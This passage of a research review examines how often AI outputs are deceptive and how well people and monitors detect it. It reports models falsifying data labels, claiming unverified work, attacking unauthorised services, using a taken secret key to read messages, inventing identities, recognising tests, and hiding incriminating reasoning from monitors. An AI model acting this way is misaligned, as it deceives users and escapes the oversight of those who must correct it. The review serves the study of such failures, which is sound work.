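The evidence suggests that which way the threshold moves depends largely on feedback. People who review AI outputs often get none, because a reviewer who accepts a deceptive answer may never find out. It is also unclear what counts as "deceptive", as the disputes over role-play and omissions show. In both respects, reviewers resemble the participants who widened a category in the experiments. As deceptive answers became rarer, reviewers might start to flag answers that were only evasive or mistaken.

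Even a small increase in the share of honest answers that judges wrongly flag creates a lot of extra work. If only ten of 1,000 answers are deceptive, an increase from 5% to 10% adds about 50 false alarms.

Many organisations might give reviewers feedback on only some of their verdicts. If a colleague investigates only the answers a reviewer flags, she will hear about her false alarms but never about her misses. If Lyu and colleagues' reasoning is right, this should make her more reluctant to flag anything. Their participants learned the correct answer every time, so they did not test this one-sided feedback. An organisation could also tell a reviewer about some of her misses if it included answers it already knew were deceptive.

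The reviewer's earlier experience may matter too. In the experiments by Levari and Lyu, targets were common at first and then became rare. Someone who trains on a test set in which half of the answers are deceptive and then moves to ordinary outputs would see a similar drop. A reviewer who has only seen honest answers has no such drop to react to. The experiment with shapes suggests that a reviewer who trained with feedback on a set where deception was rare might remain cautious about flagging answers after the feedback ended.

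The length of the material could also matter. People can see a coloured dot at a glance, but a reviewer has to search a long transcript and may stop before reaching the deceptive part. Cox found no sign that people without feedback stopped searching sooner when targets were rare, but they were searching displays of letters, which take far less time to search than a hundred pages of text. Reviewers with a deadline could stop early whatever they believe about the base rate.

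## How often AI outputs are deceptive

To predict how accurately a judge will assess an AI system's outputs, an evaluator needs an estimate of b, the share of those outputs that are deceptive. OpenAI has published relevant measurements of its own models. It reported that GPT-5.2 fabricated facts in about 0.27% of ChatGPT responses. In simulated coding work for OpenAI's employees, a monitor flagged serious misconduct of any kind in 0.06% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks and minor misconduct in about 14%.

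None of these figures measures b exactly, because each counts something narrower or broader than deceptive outputs and depends on an AI detector that makes mistakes.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI estimates such rates before it releases a model. The researchers take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next response. GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, then checks the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including banned content, such as harassment, and forms of deception, such as misleading the user about a tool. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on the new model's real conversations to see how accurate their estimates were.

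When looking for deception, the checking model also reads the reasoning the new model wrote before answering. It labels only the last response in each conversation, so the rates are per response rather than per conversation. If each response had a 0.27% chance of being deceptive, about 5% of conversations with 20 responses would contain at least one deceptive response.

The research covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It leaves out business accounts, coding work, software that connects to the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Deception rates could be quite different in these settings.

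The estimates are usually close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be 15 or about 7. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulated and real environments. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the previous model, although they did better in eight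 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

### Rates in ChatGPT

In real conversations, GPT-5.2 fabricated facts at a rate of 267.7 per 100,000 responses. The researchers had originally registered this rate as 74 because of a transcription error, which made their forecasts look better than they were.

Even the corrected figure may be too high. OpenAI suspects in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that removing personal information from conversations causes false positives in this category. Perhaps an answer looks invented when the checking model can't see the details the answer relied on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the model judging this category has lower precision, so a larger share of its flags are wrong. Some made-up facts may also be honest mistakes.

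Calculator hacking is a clearer case, because the model has a record of what it did with the tool. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI found none in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of July 2026. From the same simulation, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and conceal uncertainty 10% less often. The second difference may be due to chance, since OpenAI used a lenient significance test and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

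These rates also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that a category's rate often varied more during one model's release than between that model and the next. They caution that OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions during this time. An estimate of b from last spring may therefore be wrong today even if the model has the same name.

Outside researchers cannot access private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons. Researchers could use WildChat to compare different companies' models, but so far the team has checked the results only against ChatGPT.

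### Rates in coding work

OpenAI runs a similar simulation for Codex, its coding agent, using tasks from its own employees. An agent edits files, runs programs and contacts other services, so replaying its work with real tools could cause damage. Another AI model therefore imitates the tools' responses, using a copy of the original files.

A monitor then rates the agent's last turn for misconduct from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Severity 4 is for behaviour that belongs to a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI published these results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and later that month added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family:

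| Model | Tasks | Severity 1 or 2 | Severity 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54,218 | 19.46% | 0.135% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50,319 | 14.80% | 0.083% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 13.62% | 0.063% |

None of the three models received a severity 4 flag. In April, OpenAI had reported a severity 3 rate of 0.01% for GPT-5.5. The reported rate was more than ten times higher by July, but part of the increase may be due to OpenAI changing its severity scale and later increasing the number of categories from six to 11. Some of the rise was real, since GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI tested both in the same simulation.

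The severity 3 rate probably overstates how often these models seriously deceive anyone. OpenAI describes four of Astra's severity 3 cases, and all are mainly about exceeding permissions. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. This was a serious breach, but it didn't require Astra to mislead anyone. However, GPT-5.6 Sol once edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue, which does meet the definition of a deceptive output.

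The minor flags probably include more deception in total. OpenAI says that low-severity misconduct often consists of overstating confidence or claiming too much success, which misleads the user if the model has information showing otherwise. But the 13.62% also includes other misconduct, such as attempts to game a task's scoring. If even a quarter of these flags were correct and involved deception, b would be over 3%, about 50 times the severity 3 rate. The deception rate therefore depends heavily on whether an evaluator counts small exaggerations. Researchers who study human lying face the same choice, and most of the lies they count are trivial.

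### Tests that provoke misconduct

Other tests deliberately put models in situations where they are likely to misbehave. Some measure cheating, which means breaking the rules of a task, and others measure lying about what happened. A model can do either without the other.

OpenAI's honeypot test measures cheating with very hard hacking exercises in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI hid a second string in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on this service in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. When OpenAI reran a slightly updated version, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 59.6% of runs. A model that submits the stolen string as its own solution may also be deceiving the evaluator, but the test counts the attack whatever the model reports.

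Two other tests measure deception more directly. In one, models do coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claims that they have checked their work. GPT-5.6 Sol made such false reports four times as often as Astra. In the other, models answer a question that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions it normally uses in its products to discourage this kind of deception.

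Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for strategic deception, gave models a simulated research task about the welfare of AI systems. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or did not correct them. These responses are clearer evidence of deception than the altered labels alone, because the model had another chance to tell the truth.

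The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, though everything outside the exercise was simulated. Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, using methods that included inventing identities to win their developers' trust. This behavior combines cheating with deception of third parties, so a count of misleading reports to the user would not include it.

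### Why provoked rates are not base rates

Each of these tests measures the share of runs in which a model misbehaves under chosen conditions. To estimate b for ordinary use from that rate, an evaluator would have to know how often users create those conditions and how the model behaves under other conditions.

In OpenAI's data on banned content, no single factor converts failure rates on challenging prompts into rates in ordinary use. The company takes these prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared the two rates and found that GPT-5.1 produced harassment in response to 29.4% of the challenging prompts and in 0.07% of ordinary responses, a ratio of about 400 to 1. For sexual content from GPT-5.2, the rates were 3.9% and 0.09%, a ratio of about 44 to 1.

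The challenging prompts did not even reliably show whether a problem was getting better or worse. In 13 cases, the rate of banned content in ordinary use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Results on the challenging prompts moved in the same direction in seven of those cases, moved in the opposite direction in three and did not change in three. For instance, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 ordinary responses, but rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts. The simulations got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases.

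These comparisons do not include deception, but tests designed to provoke deception have the same weakness. OpenAI warns that it does not expect the rates in its coding deception test to match those in ordinary use. Such tests are still useful for finding out what a model will do under pressure and for comparing models in the same situation. They also produce enough deceptive outputs to study, which a random sample of ordinary responses may not.

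### Where deception is concentrated

Apollo's two results differ by a factor of about 200, although OpenAI released the models less than two months apart. An evaluator who assumed Astra would behave like its predecessor would have been badly wrong on this task.

The same model's behavior can also change a great deal with small differences in the task. When the prompt in Apollo's test explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of AI systems, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. In AISI's test, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out.

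More autonomy probably creates more opportunities for deception. A chatbot answering a history question has little to report about its own actions, but a coding agent may use tools hundreds of times and can misreport any of those steps when it summarises its work. The coding monitor's much higher rate of minor flags fits this explanation, but the comparison is weak because the ChatGPT and coding figures count different things. OpenAI also suspected that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence at its highest reasoning settings contributed to its serious misconduct. Instructions that urged it to keep going could make the problem worse.

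An average over all of a system's outputs can hide these differences. Suppose an AI system writes 99,000 chat responses and 1,000 coding reports in a week, and 0.1% of the responses and 5% of the reports are deceptive. That makes 99 deceptive responses and 50 deceptive reports, so b is about 0.15% overall. Someone who reviewed only the coding reports and relied on this average would expect one or two deceptive reports when there were actually 50.

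Human lying is similarly uneven, but an evaluator of AI outputs often knows in advance which model is writing and what kind of task it has. She can therefore estimate b separately for each combination of model and task if she has enough examples.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Nearly all the rates above are flag rates, meaning the share of outputs that a detector labels as misconduct. The flag rate differs from b because the detector misses some deceptive outputs and wrongly flags some honest ones.

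Let f be the flag rate, S the share of deceptive outputs that the detector flags, and F the share of honest outputs that it flags. Flags come from both groups, so

f = bS + (1 − b)F, and therefore b = (f − F)/(S − F).

S is the detector's lie accuracy, and F is one minus its truth accuracy. Suppose a detector flags 2% of outputs. This table shows the value of b for different error rates:

| False-alarm rate (F) | b if S is 80% | b if S is 50% |
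|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 1.5% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% |

When deception is rare, a small error in F can matter more than a large error in S. If F is 1% and S is 50% instead of 80%, the estimate rises from 1.3% to 2.0%. If F is 2% instead of 1%, the estimate falls to zero, meaning every flag is a false alarm. If F is higher than f, the formula gives a negative estimate, usually because the outputs used to measure F differ from those under review.

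OpenAI has published some evidence about S for its coding monitor. On 21 real transcripts that its staff labelled severity 3, OpenAI found that the monitor gave a rating of 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%. OpenAI also removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions to imitate an unfamiliar type of misconduct. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3.

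Even 97.6% may be optimistic. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts that the monitor has rated 3 or 4. If the 21 transcripts came from these reviews, they would not include serious cases that the monitor rated lower, and S would look higher than it is.

The monitor flagged 0.063% of Astra's tasks at severity 3, so F, the share of acceptable tasks it wrongly flagged, can be at most about 0.063%. The true rate of serious misconduct is still uncertain. If all 34 flags were correct and the monitor caught half of the serious cases, the rate would be about 0.13%. If all 34 were false alarms, the monitor found no serious misconduct. The second possibility can't be dismissed, because OpenAI says that outside synthetic tests, its monitor's severity 4 ratings have all been false positives. People can check the 34 flags by reading those tasks, but finding the missed cases would mean reading thousands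 of unflagged ones.

The minor flags are more uncertain because more of them could be false alarms. Suppose S is 80% and F is 10% for both models. The rate of minor misconduct would then be about 5% for Astra and 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with flag rates of 13.62% and 19.46%. Astra's misconduct rate would be little more than a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, whereas its flag rate is about 70% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. False alarms add a similar amount to both flag rates, which makes the models look more alike than they are.

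This assumes that the detector catches misconduct equally well in both models, which may not be true. OpenAI's monitor relies heavily on the models' written reasoning, and the same document that reports the fall in flags says Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If S has fallen, some of Astra's apparent improvement could be due to the monitor detecting a smaller share of its misconduct. If false alarms were negligible, S would have to have fallen by more than half, for example from 90% to about 42%, for the two models to be equally prone to serious misconduct.

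A fall that large seems unlikely for serious misconduct, because actions such as deleting data are visible without reading the model's reasoning. It is more plausible for deception. OpenAI notes that a monitor that sees only actions may be unable to tell an honest mistake from deliberate underperformance. The same problem arises when a model falsely claims to have checked some work, since the claim may be the only visible sign of deception and may also be an honest mistake.

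However, it is unclear how much accuracy a detector loses without the written reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the checking model in the WildChat study, the average error for deception and similar misconduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The models being checked were older than Astra and may have disguised their misconduct less.

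### When a model recognises a test

An estimate can also be wrong if a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 99–100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It seemed to recognise the tests from obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

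This shows that the model can recognise a test when someone asks, but may not consider the question otherwise. The researchers therefore also searched its written reasoning for signs that it thought someone was testing its alignment. They found these in 27% of runs on tests for scheming, 0.02% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated conversations. This suggests that replayed ChatGPT conversations rarely lead the model to suspect a test.

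Simulations that replay coding work are less convincing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI also gave an AI judge pairs of real and simulated transcripts and asked it which was real. The judge chose the simulated transcript 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

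Still, the tasks in which Astra mentioned a test cannot have changed its severity 3 rate much. Even if it behaved perfectly in all of them, its rate in the remaining tasks would be only about 0.07% rather than 0.063%. OpenAI also found that Astra had 57% fewer severity 3 flags than the other model on tasks where neither showed awareness of being tested, compared with 53% fewer overall. The effect could be larger only if Astra recognised many more tests without mentioning it.

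The potential distortion is much greater in Apollo's tests, where Astra's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 41–51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and never deceives in those, but deceives in 1% of the rest. The tests will show a deception rate of 0.5%, half the rate in real use. If the model recognises 95% of its tests, they will show a rate of 0.05%. Apollo considered Astra's low rates weak evidence about its alignment for this reason, and because Apollo had only three days for testing.

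Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, because it may do things in a simulation that it would avoid if it thought they could hurt someone. In AISI's test, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only after correctly concluding that they were fake, the 12% rate would greatly overstate the danger in real use. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before exceeding their permissions.

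## How people judge AI outputs

Deceptive AI outputs do more harm if readers do not notice the deception. In *Automated Trust*, Levine extends truth-default theory to AI by theoretical argument, without testing it. Several experiments bear on whether readers presume AI outputs are honest, but most asked people about something other than an AI system's honesty.

### Errors, lies and ratings

Suppose a coding assistant reports that a program passed its tests, although two of the 42 tests failed. A reader could respond to this report in three ways:

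- **Notice an error.** She runs the tests herself and sees two of them fail.
- **Notice a lie.** She also finds, perhaps in a log of the assistant's actions, that it had seen the failures before it wrote the report.
- **Rate the report.** She gives it four stars out of five because it is clear and helpful. Nobody has asked her whether it is honest.

Finding an error, suspecting deception and rating an answer are separate judgments. A reader might find the failed tests, assume that the assistant made an honest mistake and keep trusting it. She might also suspect deception in a report with no false sentences, for instance if the assistant listed the 40 tests that passed and left out the two that failed. Her rating is weak evidence of whether the report is accurate or whether she trusts it, because a clear report can be wrong and she can enjoy an answer that she doesn't entirely believe.

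Trust in a machine's accuracy also differs from trust in its honesty. A person who relies on a calculator expects it to be right but has no view about whether it is sincere. If people rely on chatbots in the same way, they could accept deceptive answers without presuming the chatbots are honest. Levine's theory began as an account of how people judge each other's honesty, so evidence that people over-rely on AI does not automatically support it.

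### False explanations of the news

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how people respond to a misleading AI fact-checker. Their 589 American participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, participants saw the AI system's verdict on whether the headline was true and could change their rating. Some of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

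One group saw only the verdicts, while another also saw an explanation for each, written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. To produce a misleading explanation, the researchers gave GPT-3 a true headline and had it complete the sentence "This is FALSE because", or did the reverse with a false headline. They selected explanations that suited the experiment, so participants did not see a random sample of GPT-3's writing.

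The regression that Danry and colleagues report implies these average ratings after the feedback:

| | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, verdict only | 3.62 | 2.61 |
| True headline, verdict and reason | 3.77 | 2.36 |
| False headline, verdict only | 1.68 | 2.39 |
| False headline, verdict and reason | 1.61 | 2.64 |

With correct verdicts, participants rated true headlines about two points higher than false ones. Wrong verdicts almost removed this difference, and wrong verdicts with reasons slightly reversed it. Most of the damage came from the verdict. Adding a reason moved the average rating another quarter of a point in the wrong direction, for both true and false headlines. (The paper's larger figures of 1.72 and 2.44 for true headlines are interaction terms, which compare the effect on true headlines with the effect on false ones.)

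Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones. Deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.29 points more than honest ones for false headlines, and by 0.40 points more for true headlines. But if a person rates a true headline at 4, her rating can rise by only one point when the system agrees with her, and can fall by three when it disagrees. Misleading feedback will therefore tend to produce bigger changes even if people find it no more convincing.

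Participants resisted some of the false explanations. When a reason for believing a false headline was logically valid, it raised the average rating by 0.92 points compared with honest feedback. When the reason did not support the verdict, the increase was only 0.57 points. This result fits Levine's theory, in which incoherent content is one of the triggers. It would also fit the simpler idea that people find bad arguments less convincing, whether or not they wonder about the arguer's honesty. Bad logic had no significant effect for true headlines.

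Participants who said they knew more about a topic were, if anything, more inclined to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. Those who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking did not resist the false feedback significantly better.

The experiment measures persuasion. Participants judged the headlines, and nobody asked them whether the fact-checker was honest. A participant who changed her rating from 4 to 3 might have trusted the system a little, or she might have been unsure about the headline and thought the system could easily be wrong. GPT-3's explanations also count as deceptive outputs in the sense used here only if it had information that contradicted them, and it is unclear whether it did.

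### Arguing for conspiracy theories

A conversation gives people more chances than a single explanation to notice that a model is misleading them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans in total. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but not that the researchers had instructed it to argue for or against the theory.

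The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.7 points out of 100 when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. In the second experiment, the standard version of GPT-4o produced similar changes of 11.9 and 12.9 points.

Did participants notice that the model was arguing for falsehoods? Their ratings in the first experiment suggest that most did not:

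| | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Increase in trust in AI (7-point scale) | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Bias (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The difference in bias was not significant. Participants preferred the model that promoted the conspiracy theory. If many of them had caught the model making things up, they would probably have rated its arguments lower and trusted AI less afterwards.

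These ratings are indirect evidence, though. A person can call an adviser biased without thinking he lies, and average trust can rise even if a few people become suspicious. Participants also chose theories they found partly believable, so they had less reason to object to a model that argued for the theory than to one that argued against it. Costello and colleagues suggest that this is one reason participants found the model arguing for the theory more collaborative.

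The third experiment provides evidence that some of the earlier falsehoods were deceptive rather than mistaken. The researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. An AI fact-checker gave its claims in favour of conspiracy theories an average accuracy of 90 out of 100, compared with 77 in the second experiment. Costello and colleagues infer that the model could already identify which false claims to avoid. Its earlier instructions had not required it to avoid them.

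With the new instruction, the model raised belief in a theory by only 4.8 points when arguing for it, but still lowered belief by 11.2 points when arguing against it. The increase was smaller than before partly because the model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of conversations. It often began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it presented accurate facts.

Accurate claims could mislead people. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a conspiracy theory still raised belief in it by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", or using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model might describe a real government programme in detail but leave out the evidence that it had nothing to do with the alleged plot, so a reader who checked each sentence would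 find no error.

### Training on human approval

Danry and Costello's teams set up their models to mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training meant to improve a model could make it more misleading. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually has three stages. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If people rate convincing errors highly, the training can reward those errors too.

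Wen and colleagues trained small versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, which are long out of date. For questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), Llama 2 chose between two answers and argued for its choice. DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

The researchers then paid people to check the results, with more pay for correct decisions. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer to decide whether it was right, and they could see the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

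The task was to find errors, so the nearest equivalent of L is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators did not approve, and the equivalent of T is the share of correct outputs that they approved. Wen and colleagues report the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, and subtracting it from 1 gives L.

The change in T follows from two other results. Total approvals consist of right outputs approved and wrong outputs approved, while total mistakes consist of right outputs rejected and wrong outputs approved. Subtracting mistakes from approvals cancels the wrong outputs. If a share c of outputs are right, the difference is

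approvals − mistakes = c(2T − 1).

The training hardly changed c, which was about half for the questions, so T changed there by roughly as many points as this difference did. In the first question-answering setting, for example, approvals rose by 6.0 points and mistakes by 15.6, so T fell by about 10 points.

| | L before | L after | Change in T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on ratings for this task | 59.0% | 34.9% | about −10 points |
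| Questions, reward based on general preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% | about +2 points |
| Programs | 70.4% | 52.1% | about 0 |

The changes in T are approximate. L comes only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It also includes evaluators who said they were unsure, so it overstates how many errors people positively identified.

Even so, the evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and did not just change their threshold. Suppose that they first approved 60% of right answers (T). If only their threshold had changed, a drop from 53% to 30% in the share of wrong answers they rejected (L) would have raised T to about 81%. T rose by only about 2 points in that setting.

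Greater carelessness does not seem to explain this. Evaluators spent the full three minutes on each question both before and after training. They spent slightly longer on programs written after training, an average of 558 seconds rather than 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

Before training, Llama 2 sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed its errors. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found more persuasive. DeepSeek-Coder's programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

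### A dispute over the cause

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training had produced much of this effect. Wen's code cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it.

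Under these conditions, Llama 2 could hardly learn to answer correctly more often. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated one of the two question-answering settings with complete passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains much of the failure to learn. Even then, the newer model's accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the choice of model and other changes also mattered.

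Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that shortening texts is common in training, at least outside the richest companies, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check long documents. The second defence has some merit, since a busy reviewer often judges an argument without reading the source. But the team's own human evaluators had the passage, and the original paper presented its method as standard practice without mentioning these restrictions.

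Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the experiment in which people judged the answers, so the figures for L still measure how well those people judged those outputs. Their criticism mainly weakens the claim that ordinary training would make outputs so misleading. For programs, they found shortened problem descriptions and a tight limit on the length of answers. These might have encouraged dense code, but they did not test how much of the effect this explains. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

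### Were the wrong answers lies?

Chandna and colleagues' finding also affects whether Wen's experiment is evidence about lie detection. If Llama 2 usually had too little of the passage to work out the answer, then most of its wrong choices were errors rather than lies, because it had not worked out a right answer to contradict. The people who approved those choices were therefore mostly missing errors.

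The invented quotations are closer to deception. A model given part of a passage might have information showing that a sentence is not in the passage. But the model might also be unable to rule out that the sentence comes from the part it never saw, or the quotation could be a fluent guess. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test like those researchers use to label lies, such as asking the model neutrally whether the passage contains the sentence.

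People could be either better or worse at noticing lies than errors. A lie leaves more kinds of evidence because the system's actions or earlier statements may contradict it, which can't happen with an error if the system never had the right information. On the other hand, a system that knows the truth can avoid the points that a reader is likely to check. The paltering in Costello's experiments shows that a misleading account can contain very few errors.

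An evaluator should therefore not put Wen's L of 30–52% into the Park–Levine equation and treat the result as accuracy at detecting deceptive outputs. The figures come from difficult, timed tasks, and they measure how often people accepted wrong answers.

### Reasons to expect less trust

People might trust AI outputs less than they trust what other people tell them, for several reasons. They may distrust text because a machine wrote it, and they see warnings that chatbots make mistakes. They can also reject a chatbot's answer without insulting anyone.

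Evidence on the first point is mixed. Marginal Revolution's *Do people trust humans more than Chat GPT?* (2023) quotes the summary of an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of statements by humans and by ChatGPT. When participants were not told who had written a statement, they trusted it more if they believed the author was human. When they were told, they were equally sceptical of humans and ChatGPT and paid for fact-checks more often. Identifying the author seems to have made people think about accuracy, even when the author was human. The experiment dates from ChatGPT's first year, and people's expectations may have changed since.

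In a later experiment, however, 1,059 people evaluated information about nanoparticles in sunscreen and found it more credible from a scientist than from a chatbot. A source label can thus lower the credibility of everything a chatbot says, but it doesn't help readers decide which of its answers to doubt.

The difference between general suspicion and suspicion prompted by a specific trigger matters when deception is rare. Suppose that ten of 1,000 answers are deceptive, and a reader accepts 90% of the honest answers and catches 20% of the deceptive ones. If a label makes her generally more suspicious, she might accept only 80% of the honest answers and catch 30% of the deceptive ones. She would then catch three deceptive answers instead of two, but wrongly doubt 198 honest answers instead of 99. A trigger that appears mainly in deceptive answers, such as a contradiction between a report and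 a log, could help her catch more of them with few extra false alarms.

General warnings may not lower trust. In a related experiment with 508 people, a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Their existing attitudes mattered more. A notice beside every answer resembles the instructions to look for lies that Clare's participants mostly ignored. Levine's example of a warning from someone else differs because it concerns a particular speaker or claim.

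After their experiments, Costello and colleagues warned participants who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory that the AI system had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. People can therefore revise their beliefs when they learn that a particular account was deceptive. Participants received the warning and the corrections together, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of the warning alone.

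Readers may also form a settled view of chatbots and apply it to every answer. In another experiment, people could check a chatbot's answers with a web search. Whether they did depended mainly on their existing views, such as prior trust in chatbots, and less on the answers. Some checked regardless of what the chatbot said, while others trusted it by default. This result fits poorly with a theory in which features of a message trigger doubt, unless the answers contained few such features.

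After getting bad answers from an AI assistant, people might trust it less in general or examine each claim more closely. The design of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) can distinguish these effects. Participants first work through four questions with an assistant that is right every time, half of the time or never. The researchers then measure how much the assistant changes their confidence when it argues for true and false claims. If a bad record only reduces general trust, both kinds of claim should become less persuasive. If it makes people think harder about each claim, which is one of the study's hypotheses, false claims should lose more persuasiveness than true ones.

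### When there is nobody to offend

Wen's evaluators approved 65–70% of the trained models' wrong answers to the reading questions, even though rejecting an answer harmed nobody and earned them more money if the answer was wrong. Reluctance to accuse therefore cannot explain their trust. A convincing argument and too little time are enough to make people accept false answers, but this result concerns errors and doesn't show how the same people would respond to lies.

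*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) studied whether people agree with an AI model's judgments about who is lying. Participants tended to reject the model's confident accusations. One proposed explanation is that a confident accusation without enough justification could not overcome their presumption that the speaker was honest, and that they were aware of the social harm a false accusation can cause.

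But participants also moved away from the model's verdict when it was confident that a statement was *truthful*. If they had been acting out of concern for the speaker, they would have welcomed that verdict. The results fit better with another explanation the researchers offer, that people overestimate their own ability to spot lies and regard a very confident model as overconfident. The experiment also did not fully reproduce the truth bias found in earlier research. People can evidently distrust an AI system's verdict whether it is "truthful" or "deceptive", which is another form of general distrust rather than a response to signs of deception.

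### Measuring truth bias towards an AI

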